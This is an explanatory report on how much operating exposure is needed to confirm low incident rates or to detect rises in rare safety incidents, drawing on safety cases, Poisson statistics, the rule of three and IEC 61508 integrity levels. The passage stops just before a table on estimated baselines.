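# How much field experience it takes to detect a rise in rare safety incidents

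## What does it mean to check a safety assumption by counting incidents?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and petrochemicals prepare one before a major decision, such as whether to put a new system into service, and a reviewer or regulator examines it. The practice grew out of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that developers could follow every design rule without assessing the safety of the whole system. Developers of self-driving cars have since adopted it, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems should do the same.

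A safety case is largely a prediction, written before the system has met the full variety of real use, so some of its assumptions may turn out to be false. Once the system is operating, the operator can check them by counting harmful events and comparing the count with the number expected from the safety case. This is easy for common events. But for events that should happen once in a million hours, the count stays at or near zero for a long time whether or not the safety case is sound. The practical question is how much operation an observer must watch before the count is informative.

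Testing before release rarely removes the need for such a check. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) imagined a developer with 10 million miles of road tests and 100 million miles of recorded driving. Even if the tests pass without an incident, many of the hazards that occur once per 100 million miles will be missing from the recordings, and a large fleet will meet them. They concluded that developers will have to deploy with wide error bars around the safety they expect, and narrow them with field data.

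### From an assumption to an indicator

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective can be numerical. In their sketch for an AI system, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The scope contains the assumptions, which the safety case relies on but which could turn out false in operation. In the same sketch, the developer allows a margin for improvements in the model's capabilities after release and must write a new safety case once improvements exceed it.

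A violation occurs when an assumption does not hold during operation, whether or not harm follows. An incident is a recorded harmful event of a defined kind. For example, lecture slides by Koopman (2021) contain the argument that a car avoids pedestrians because it detects them and manoeuvres around them. If the car overlooks a pedestrian on the far pavement, it has violated the assumption about detection, but no incident follows.

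UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires safety performance indicators, which bring field data into the safety argument. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric supported by evidence, a threshold to compare it with, and a claim in the safety case that depends on the comparison. The metric has to come from measurement, so a theoretical calculation does not qualify. A 1% rate of missed detections on one camera becomes an indicator only after someone has worked out what rate the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Smoothness of ride in corners is an ordinary performance figure unless a claim in the safety case depends on it.

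The comparison yields true or false. On Koopman and Kane's definition, "false" means that the field data have falsified the claim, and somebody must repair the argument or the system. A "true" result is much less conclusive. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator stays true, because an indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. They also distinguish lagging indicators, which record past harm, from leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which may warn of harm before it happens. Incident counts are lagging indicators, and under UL 4600 developers cannot rely on lagging indicators alone.

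Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single such incident does not invalidate the safety case, since it may be the one that the budget allows. The analyst has to check whether there have been too many across the whole fleet's history. A threshold on a count therefore has to be stated with the exposure, which is the amount of operation observed and can be measured in hours, miles, demands or conversations. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, include the exposure in the indicator. Their example, for an aircraft that taxies without a pilot's control, is at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations.

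### From a violation to a recorded incident

A hypothetical service runs one million operating hours a quarter, and its developers assume in their safety case that it will have one serious incident per million hours. One assumption behind that figure is that an on-call human operator answers within a minute when the service requests help. The developers allow for 100 late answers per million hours and estimate that one late answer in 200 leads to a serious incident, which comes to half an incident per million hours. All other causes account for the other half.

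In general, let violations occur at a rate of v per hour, let each end in an incident with probability h, and let incidents with other causes add a background rate b. The incident rate that an observer sees is then

observed rate = b + v·h

For the service, that is 0.5 + 100 × 0.005 = 1 incident per million hours. This is its baseline rate, which applies when the safety case holds.

The formula shows that the incident count is only loosely connected to the assumption under test. Suppose a staffing cut doubles the late answers to 200 per million hours. The incident rate rises from one to 1.5 per million hours, so the rate ratio, the new incident rate divided by the baseline rate, is only 1.5. Late answers would have to triple before the incident rate doubled. The count also cannot show whether v, the rate of late answers, or h, the fraction that lead to harm, has changed. If answers were late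 as often as before but one in 100 led to harm, the incident rate would again be 1.5. And if the late answers doubled in the same month that an unrelated repair removed the whole background, the incident rate would stay at one per million hours even though the assumption failed twice as often as planned. An operator who could count late answers directly would have far more events to work with.

The probability h usually depends on several layers of protection, which Denney and Pai draw as barriers along a chain from an initiating threat to its consequence. If worn or hidden markings cause the taxiing aircraft's camera system to lose the centre line, the aircraft can switch to another system, and if it still strays too far, it can use emergency braking. It leaves the runway only if all these barriers fail. Airport staff who relax a barrier to get more aircraft through raise h without changing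 v. Denney and Pai worry most about this case, which safety engineers call practical drift. Staff relax the barriers in a series of small steps, and each step seems harmless because more operation without an incident follows it.

### What chance alone does to the count

Even if the service's true rate is exactly one incident per million hours, no one should expect exactly one incident every quarter. Some quarters will have none and some will have two or three. The usual description of this scatter is the Poisson model. If m is the average number of incidents for the exposure in question, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

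P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718. When the safety case holds, m is the baseline count, the baseline rate multiplied by the exposure. For one quarter of the service it is 1.

The probability of a quiet quarter can be worked out without the formula. If the quarter is divided into a million one-hour slots, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an incident, the chance that all of them pass without an incident is 0.999999 raised to the power of a million, or about 37%. If the rate has doubled, each slot has a two-in-a-million chance of an incident, and the chance of a quiet quarter falls to about 14%. A quiet quarter is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the safety case is right as if the rate has doubled, which is weak evidence that the rate has not doubled. Similarly, Koopman and Wagner's developer has a 37% chance of recording 100 million miles without capturing a hazard that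 arises on average once per 100 million miles.

These figures hold only under conditions that *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) set out for engineers who wanted to certify software from its operating logs. Ladkin and Littlewood thought that "plugging in the numbers" from such logs generally fails because the conditions do not hold.

- **Independence.** One incident must not make another more or less likely. If the service's incidents always came in threes, say because each faulty update caused three before anyone withdrew it, then 72% of quarters would be quiet at the same average rate.
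- **A constant rate.** The chance of an incident per hour must stay the same over the period. That includes the mix of situations the system meets, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix must be identical, since similar is not enough. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Past logs contain no such combination; a new user's data occasionally do, and the software then stops doing its job despite a spotless record.
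- **Complete recording.** Every incident must enter the count. If staff record only half of them, the service has a 61% chance of a quarter with nothing on file at its baseline rate. If reporting then improves, the count doubles on average with no change in safety.

The constant rate is the hardest of these assumptions to defend for software that changes often. Koopman (2025) objected to such calculations in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, because every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. A reply, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, granted that the assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation. It argued that if a claim needs more evidence than exists even when all past operation counts as relevant, it certainly needs more in reality. The Poisson model therefore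 seems best used here to estimate how much exposure is needed, under favourable conditions, to confirm that a rate is low.

### False alarms and missed rises

To turn a count into a check, the operator has to choose a number of incidents that will trigger an alarm. Two probabilities describe how good the choice is. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the test signals a rise when there is none. Power is the chance that it signals a rise of a stated size when that rise has happened. For one quarter of the service, the Poisson formula gives:

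| Alarm if the quarter has at least | False-alarm probability | Power if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 incident | 63% | 86% |
| 2 incidents | 26% | 59% |
| 3 incidents | 8% | 32% |
| 4 incidents | 2% | 14% |

No threshold in the table is satisfactory. An operator who investigates after every incident will catch most doublings of the incident rate, but will also raise a false alarm in most quarters when the rate has not changed. Waiting for four incidents makes false alarms rare but misses six doublings out of seven. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the operator needs more exposure to reduce both.

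The second row also applies to Denney and Pai's runway indicator. A fleet whose true rate is exactly the target of one runway departure per million operations will exceed "at most one in a million" by chance in about 26% of million-operation periods. Koopman and Kane's statement that a crossed threshold falsifies the claim is therefore too strong for a rare event, unless the threshold allows for chance.

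Regulators have encountered both errors in practice. In 2002 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a year-long trial, at 20 reactor units, of a new index for the systems that keep an accident from getting worse. It reported in *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* (2005) that some of the indicators were "invalid" because one failure beyond normal expectation was enough to move a system out of the green band. Others were "insensitive" because only a very large number of similar failures would have moved a system out of that band. The staff proposed capping the weight of the single most significant failure to deal with the first problem, and adding a decision rule, the "backstop", to deal with the second.

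A high threshold has another drawback when the incidents are serious, because people are harmed while the count builds up. Koopman and Wagner argued that a developer who suspects a car is unsafe should not wait for several fatal crashes before acting, and they wanted developers to respond to every incident, including near misses. An operator can do that and still keep the statistical test, investigating each incident to find its cause and using the test to check whether incidents of that kind have become more frequent.

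### A limit and a rise are different questions

Whether an incident rate is below a limit and whether it has risen are separate questions, though the same data can help answer both. If the limit is one incident per million hours, a service that has had a rate of three since its first day is over the limit, even though its rate has never risen. Another service's rate could triple from 0.2 to 0.6 and still be within the limit.

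Denney and Pai contrast their work on changes in risk with work on whether a system meets its target. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, one of the taxiing aircraft's barriers failed in 8 of 32 tests before deployment. After staff relaxed it, it failed in 4 of 10 operations. When Denney and Pai combined the new data with the old, the estimated probability of leaving the runway rose by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk category was still "low".

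To detect a rise, the analyst also needs a baseline, which is often the least reliable number involved. It may come from the safety case, which makes it an assumption too, or from an earlier period of operation, which makes it subject to random variation. Koopman warned in his 2025 message that baselines for human drivers vary with many factors and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one.

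Counting incidents also changes the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as starting from the presumption that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing arguments to the contrary. Under that presumption, a quarter without incidents is far from enough evidence. By the rule of three, a standard shortcut for records without incidents, it takes about three million incident-free hours to support a limit of one incident per million hours with 95% confidence. A test for a rise starts from the opposite presumption, that the baseline rate still holds, and rejects it only when enough incidents accumulate. The same quarter would raise no alarm, even though a quarter without incidents would still occur one time in seven if the rate had doubled.

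## What does a record without incidents show?

A record without incidents puts an upper limit on the incident rate, and more exposure lowers that limit. The limit is the highest true rate at which a clean record would still be plausible.

Suppose a system has handled n demands without a failure, and each demand has the same unknown probability p of ending in failure, independently of the others. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5%. Any higher value would make the clean record rarer still, so the analyst treats it as ruled out. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

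p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For a system that runs continuously, the Poisson model gives the same rule. The chance of no incidents, e^(−m), falls to 5% when the expected number of incidents, m, reaches 3.0. Dividing 3 by the hours observed gives the upper bound on the hourly rate. At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the 3 becomes 4.6.

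This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces discussion of it in the medical literature back to 1975, but most writers credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who explained it in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is good for about 30 or more observations. Even for 20, it gives an upper bound of 15%, close to the exact 14%, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) noted in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

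Eypasch and his colleagues wanted to warn other surgeons about complication rates of zero. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder in which no patient died or lost a limb from a blood-vessel injury. The upper bounds on the rate of these injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the series.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand that is closer to the problem of detecting a rise. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent could be 12 times as dangerous as the old one. If it were exactly as dangerous, 167 patients in a row would have no serious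 reaction 78% of the time, and if it were twice as dangerous, 61% of the time. It would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to support the claim that the new agent is no worse.

For the hypothetical service, a quarter without incidents gives an upper bound of three incidents per million hours. That rules out anything worse than a tripling of the baseline rate, but not a doubling. Ruling out a doubling would take 1.5 million hours without incidents.

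### What the confidence level means

According to the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, "95% confidence" means that if many people repeated the observation and each computed a bound, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true rate. Under this standard definition, the probability has no meaning for a single bound already computed, so it is not the probability that the true rate is below that bound. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) explains confidence in roughly that second way, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question.

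If 1,000 services all have a true rate of two incidents per million hours and each runs for three million hours, two or three of them will have no incidents by luck. Their operators will each report an upper bound of one per million hours, which is below the true rate. The procedure still meets its stated confidence level, because most of the other operators see several incidents and compute higher bounds, so about 98% of the 1,000 bounds lie above the true rate. But that confidence level applies to all 1,000 services together and cannot be relied on for only those with clean records. To get a probability for one particular service, the analyst needs a prior distribution for its rate.

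The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Under regulatory guidance, drug companies are supposed to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect that nobody saw in the trials but doctors reported later. According to the drug-safety review, this can make a side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound however rare the effect is.

A high estimate of the rate is also not always the cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The child's chance of having the disorder is about 2% if the doctors use the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 100% if they use the observed rate of zero. Winkler and colleagues' own estimate, which also used expert opinion about the test, was 5%, so the rule-of-three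 bound understated the danger to the child.

An operator looking for a rise can make the same mistake of treating the upper bound as the actual rate. Suppose the service had run for a million hours in a trial without an incident, and the operator took the bound of three incidents per million hours as the baseline rate. If the true rate were one per million and later tripled, it would only equal that baseline, and the test would be unlikely to raise an alarm.

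### Zero because too little was observed

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A recent experiment on language models shows why the second question matters.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, tested whether small language models explain a failure at greater length when failures are rarer. Three models repeatedly called a software tool that Mao made fail at random with a chosen probability. Mao expected the explanations to lengthen at first as failures became rarer, then to collapse once failures were too rare to stand out. The experiment used eight failure probabilities, from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000. At each one, Mao ran 30 test cells, each a combination of model,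 prompt style and the information shown to the model. At the six lowest probabilities, each cell had 50 trials.

At the three lowest failure probabilities (1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000), none of the 90 cells, 30 at each probability, contained a failure. This is close to what the formula (1 − p)^50 predicts, which is an average of 28.5, 29.3 and 29.9 empty cells out of 30. But in a graph of the averages, the empty cells looked like the collapse that Mao had predicted. Mao then ran a second experiment that forced one failure in every cell at these probabilities. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, the length of their explanations levelled off at 17 to 19 words instead of collapsing.

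Mao set the failure probabilities, so the true values were known. Someone who had only the record of one empty cell could have concluded from the rule of three that the failure probability was below about 6%, 60 times the highest of the three real values. Pooling the 30 cells at one probability would give 1,500 trials and a bound of 0.2%, still too high to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000. However, Mao used the same random seed for every cell at a given probability, so the cells probably shared one schedule of failures. If they did, 30 empty cells are hardly more informative than one, and the pooled bound is too low.

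### After one or two incidents

A record with one incident still gives a bound, which is the average count m at which one incident or none would occur only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−m)·(1 + m) = 0.05 gives m = 4.74. For two incidents, m²/2 is added inside the parentheses, and the bound is 6.30. The Particle Data Group lists these 95% figures, and *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a table on Hanley's university website, also has the 99% figures. The last column of this report's table applies the figures to one year of the hypothetical service, or four million hours.

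| Incidents observed | Bound on the average count, 95% | Bound on the average count, 99% | 95% bound on the service's rate after a year, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 | 1.58 |

At the baseline rate, the service should have about four incidents in a year. Even if it has only one, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still above the limit of one per million hours. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, the operator needs 4.74 million hours with one incident or 6.3 million with two.

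If a service only just meets its limit, its operator will therefore seldom be able to prove it. When the true rate is exactly at the limit of one incident per million hours, the chance of three million hours passing without an incident is 5%. The chance is 22% if the true rate is half the limit, and 74% if it is a tenth. Anyone who plans to demonstrate a limit with a clean record needs a system whose true incident rate is several times lower than the limit.

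### Stopping rules after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discussed a nuclear reactor with a software-based protection system that had to shut it down safely on demand. The design required a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 demands, a modest figure because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup without software. The utility offered to demonstrate this on a simulator that could generate realistic demands. For 99% confidence, the system had to handle 4,603 demands without a failure, close to the 4,600 that the rule gives, and the parties agreed on 5,000.

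A system that fails one demand can still meet the target, since one failure in a total of 6,636 demands again gives a 99% bound of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright nevertheless thought a regulator could reasonably refuse to license it, because a system this critical should not get a licence while it contains a known fault. The regulator previously knew only that some small fraction of demands might fail, but the failure reveals a specific situation in which the reactor may not shut down, so the regulator can insist on a repair.

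Repairing the program changes it, so the 6,636 demands would come partly from a version that no longer exists. The regulator wanted to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the original test, with no credit for the earlier successes. This rule can be too lenient because it also ignores earlier failures. A system whose chance of failure stays at exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand passes a 4,603-demand test about once in 100 attempts, so a developer who is allowed to keep trying will eventually pass.

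Littlewood and Wright proposed counting the failure, and the demands before it, toward the next test. Their calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. It requires a total of 4,602 demands without a failure or 6,635 with one, in each case one fewer than the conventional calculation. The next test runs for whatever remains of the total. If the system fails on the first demand, the repaired system must handle another 6,634 without a failure. If it fails on the 2,033rd, the next test is as long as the original, and after a later failure it is shorter. A failure on the last demand of the first test leaves only 2,033 more.

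They were uneasy about that last result because a system that has just failed gets an easier test. So they preferred to set the target as a prediction, such as a 99% probability that the next 46 demands all succeed. This also takes 4,602 clean demands at the start. But under the flat prior, the predicted chance that the next demand fails is (j + 1)/(N + 2) after j failures in N demands. The first failure doubles the numerator, so the total number of demands has to roughly double too, to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the next test takes 4,627 demands, slightly more than the first.

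The prediction-based rule seems better for a system whose failures are intolerable. However, both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure probability unchanged, a weakness that Littlewood and Wright acknowledged. This assumption is pessimistic if the repair works, but optimistic if the repair introduces a new fault, which could be much worse than the old one.

### Exposure for the IEC 61508 integrity levels

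IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and software systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously. Ladkin applied the rule of three to these limits and obtained the hours below for functions that run continuously. The last column shows how long the hypothetical service, at one million hours a quarter, would take to accumulate them.

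| Level | Limit on dangerous failures | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% | Time for the service, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 4 weeks |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 9 months |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 7.5 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 75 years |

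For safety functions that act only on demand, the maximum allowed failure rate ranges from 1 in 10 demands at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Showing with 95% confidence that a function meets its limit takes 30 demands without a failure at SIL 1 and 30,000 at SIL 4.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces another version of the table, from an annex to the standard. Most of its figures are ten times higher than Ladkin's, because the annex uses the stricter end of each level's band of failure rates and Ladkin uses the more lenient end. For SIL 4, the band runs from 1 failure in 100 million hours to 1 in a billion. Ladkin's figures are enough to show that a function belongs in its band. On the annex's figures, the service would need 750 years to support a claim of SIL 4.

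A record with enough hours must also meet the conditions of the statistical model. Ladkin describes a client who wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, more than three times the table's requirement at 95% confidence. But an operating system is unlikely to meet the Poisson model's condition of a constant rate. It accumulates internal state as it runs, so an hour just after start-up is not equivalent to an hour after months of running. The client could treat each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial, but then future runs would need the same mix of input sequences as past ones, and hardly any sequence occurs twice. Ladkin concluded that the demonstration was close to infeasible. It is much more feasible for software that returns to a fixed starting state after each demand, as some nuclear protection systems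 do.

Hidden dependencies can also make a long record misleading. Ladkin tells of developers who assured their assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No number of incident-free hours with GPS available would have revealed this dependency.

### Does software have a failure rate at all?

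Some engineers reject this calculation for software. Metal parts fail at measurable rates because they corrode and wear out, but software does neither. A faulty program fails only when the conditions that trigger the fault occur, and then it fails every time. Engineers call such failures systematic rather than random. Standards differ on what this implies. IEC 61508 classes software failures as systematic, yet its annex offers statistical methods for software with a long operating history. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, warns against treating its software levels as failure rates.

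Daniels and Tudor defend the aviation view with examples. One program counts its runs in a 16-bit counter, which wraps round to zero after 65,535 and causes an error. After 65,535 successful runs, the rule of three gives a failure probability below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run without failure for 35,040 hours, to the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

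Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically. Daniels and Tudor quote their reply that nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail. The randomness is in when those inputs arrive. If one demand in 1,000 has the combination of features that triggers a fault, and demands arrive in no particular order, the failures will look just like those of a component with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. This probability depends on both the program and its operational profile, the mix of situations in which it is used, so the same program could have a failure probability of 1 in 10 for one customer and zero for another.

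This reply is convincing for faults that depend on unpredictable inputs, such as an unusual set of sensor readings, but not for the two examples, where the calendar or a slowly filling counter triggers the fault. A large fleet makes that kind of fault more dangerous. A thousand copies of the leap-year program would have run for a total of 35 million hours without failure in the four years, enough for SIL 3 at 95% confidence on Ladkin's figures, and then all of them would have failed on the same day. Daniels and Tudor similarly say that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them will run for two hours.

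Daniels and Tudor go too far when they say that the mathematics requires a record with no failures and that the experiment must restart after any failure. Littlewood and Wright's totals show that the method can handle failures, but it cannot treat repaired failures as if they had never happened. Daniels and Tudor are right that 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since fixed, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours with none, even though neither program has a known fault at the end.

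### When the assumptions behind the bound may be false

An operator's bound holds only under certain assumptions, and the dispute leaves some doubt about whether they are true. In a 2015 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin argued that every method of assessing a system leaves considerable uncertainty. Even someone who proves a program correct, he said, relies on the proof checker and on having a complete list of things to prove. Drew Rae, another participant, replied that the statistical models cannot be used to test their own assumptions, so the size of the uncertainty is unknown.

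Bishop (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, agreed with Rae that this was the key problem and wrote down a worst case. If the assumptions are wrong, suppose that the system fails on every demand. Then

expected failure probability = P(assumptions wrong) × 1 + P(assumptions right) × bound

For the reactor protection system, the bound was 0.001. If the assessor is 99% sure that the simulator's demands are realistic and that the other assumptions hold, the remaining 1% doubt raises the result to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, which is 11 times the bound. Ten times as much testing would lower the bound to 0.0001 but the result only to about 0.0101. Without more testing, reducing the doubt to 0.1% would lower the result to about 0.002.

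The formula is crude, partly because it treats the failure probability as certain to be below the bound whenever the assumptions are right. Littlewood and Wright had warned against this. Even if 99% confidence is read as a probability, there is a 1% chance that the failure probability is somewhere between 0.001 and 1, and the test doesn't show where. More evidence can reduce such doubts, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues thought it would rarely remove them completely (*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, 2011). The doubt is also difficult to quantify. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed deriving a probability for a safety argument from the way the argument breaks its claims into smaller ones (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025).

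Assuming that every demand fails is too pessimistic for most systems, so an operator can use a more realistic figure. Suppose the hypothetical service has run for three million hours without an incident, which gives a bound of one per million. The operator thinks there is a 10% chance that next year's users will differ from past users in a way that raises the rate to 20 per million. The expected rate is then at most 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 per million hours. More hours without an incident among present users would reduce only the 0.9 in that sum, so the operator would gain more from finding out how the new users will behave.

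## How much exposure is needed to detect that a rate has risen?

To detect a doubling of an incident rate with reasonable reliability, an operator needs enough exposure to expect about nine incidents at the old rate. The hypothetical service, which has a baseline rate of one incident per million hours, would need nine million hours, or two and a quarter years of operation. Detecting a 20% rise would take it more than 40 years.

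### The test for a fixed exposure

These figures come from a test that epidemiologists use to plan studies of rare diseases. *Design Considerations* (Breslow and Day, 1987), a chapter of a handbook on cancer statistics, describes the test for studies that follow a group of people and compare the number of deaths from a disease with the number that national death rates predict. An operator can follow the same steps with incidents.

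The operator first fixes the exposure and multiplies it by the baseline rate to get the baseline count, which is 4 for one year of the service. The operator then finds the alarm count, the smallest number of incidents for which the probability of seeing that many or more is at most 5% if the baseline rate still holds. A Poisson count with a mean of 4 is 8 or more with a probability of 5.1% and 9 or more with a probability of 2.1%, so the alarm count is 9. This is a one-sided test because only high counts matter.

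The last step is to compute the power. If the rate has doubled, the mean is 8 instead of 4, and the chance of at least 9 incidents is 41%. A year of operation would therefore miss a doubling more often than not. The same steps give these results for other exposures:

| Exposure of the service | Alarm count | False-alarm probability | Power if the rate is 1.5 times the baseline | Power if it has doubled | Power if it has tripled |
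|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4 | 2% | 7% | 14% | 35% |
| 1 year | 9 | 2% | 15% | 41% | 84% |
| 2¼ years | 15 | 4% | 38% | 79% | over 99% |
| 5 years | 29 | 3% | 60% | 97% | over 99% |

Because incidents come in whole numbers, longer exposure can slightly reduce the power of a test held to the 5% limit. When exposure increases from six quarters to seven, the alarm count rises from 11 to 13, and the power to detect a doubling falls from 65% to 64%. In the one-year test, an operator who accepted a false-alarm probability of 5.1% could set the alarm at 8 incidents and raise the power from 41% to 55%. That seems better than insisting on 5%, which is only a convention.

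The test also assumes that the operator chooses the exposure in advance and checks the count only once, because repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm. The rise has to happen before the period begins. If the rate doubles halfway through the two and a quarter years, the average rate over the period is 1.5 times the baseline, and the power drops from 79% to 38%.

### A formula for the exposure

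An approximation shows what determines the exposure needed. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, almost regardless of the mean. Let E be the count expected at the baseline rate and r the rate ratio the operator wants to detect. The square root of the count is centred on √E if the rate has not changed and on √(rE) if it has risen.

To keep false alarms at 5%, the operator has to set the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above √E. To get 80% power, √(rE) has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the alarm. Statisticians write these two numbers as z_α and z_β. Since one standard deviation is a half, the gap between the two centres must be

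√(rE) − √E = (z_α + z_β)/2

and solving for E gives

baseline count needed = (z_α + z_β)² / [4(√r − 1)²]

Breslow and Day checked this formula against exact Poisson probabilities. For a rate ratio of 2.31, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, the formula gives a baseline count of 10.01, and the exact answer is 10.0. They considered the formula inadequate only for very small studies that look for large increases. The last two rows of the next table are such cases, so they show exact values instead of the formula's 1.0 and 0.33. All rows assume a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

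| Rate ratio to detect | Baseline count needed | Alarm count | Hours at a baseline of 1 per million | Hours at a baseline of 1 per billion | Time for the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 170 | 193 | 170 million | 170 billion | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 31 | 41 | 31 million | 31 billion | 8 years |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 9 million | 9 billion | 2¼ years |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4 | 1.1 million | 1.1 billion | 3 months |
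| 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 300,000 | 300 million | 4 weeks |

The count needed depends only on the rate ratio and the error probabilities that the operator accepts. The exposure needed is that count divided by the baseline rate, so detecting the same proportional rise takes more exposure in a safer system. If the service's baseline rate were one incident per billion hours, detecting a doubling would take about 2,250 years.

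Small rises take a lot of exposure to detect because, when r is close to 1, halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the count needed. Detecting them also requires an accurate baseline. If the baseline were taken to be 1 per million hours but the service's true rate had always been 1.2, a test designed to detect a 20% rise would raise an alarm about 80% of the time, even though the rate had not changed.

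Stricter error limits increase the required exposure less steeply. To detect a doubling, the baseline count must rise from 9 to about 15 if the false-alarm probability is cut from 5% to 1%.

The formula also gives the number of extra incidents that occur while the exposure needed to detect a rise accumulates. For a doubling, the service has about 18 incidents instead of 9. A system with a baseline of one incident per billion hours would also have nine extra incidents, but over a thousand times as much operation. A 20% rise results in 34 extra incidents, and a tenfold rise in about three.

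*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that minor collisions are much more common than severe ones, so it takes fewer miles to draw conclusions about them. It also notes that larger differences in collision rates take fewer miles to detect. Waymo, a self-driving-car company, had then driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, which was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rates of the two mildest classes of collision.

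### When the baseline is an estimate

So far the baseline rate has been a fixed number, such as the figure in the safety case. When the baseline is estimated from past operation instead, the test also has to allow for random variation in the past incident count.

Suppose the service had three incidents in the year before a staffing cut and eight in the year after. If the true mean before the cut were three a year, the chance of eight or more incidents at that rate would be only 1.2%, and the operator would raise an alarm. But three incidents could easily have come from a year with a true mean of five or six.

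The usual solution is to look only at how the incidents divide between the two periods. If the rate did not change, each of the 11 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, just as a coin is equally likely to land on either side. The chance of at least eight heads in 11 tosses is 11%, so the evidence for a rise is weak. When the periods differ in length, the coin is biased in proportion. With t₀ hours before the change and t₁ hours after it, each incident falls in the later period with probability

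p = t₁ / (t₀ + t₁)

*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains that comparing two rates reduces to testing a single binomial probability, and that the test works the same way whatever the unknown underlying rate is. Statisticians call it a conditional test because it takes the total number of incidents as given.

The price is a large loss of power. Breslow and Day calculated how many incidents the earlier period must be expected to contain for 80% power at 5% false alarms. For a doubling of the service's rate, their figures translate into these exposures:

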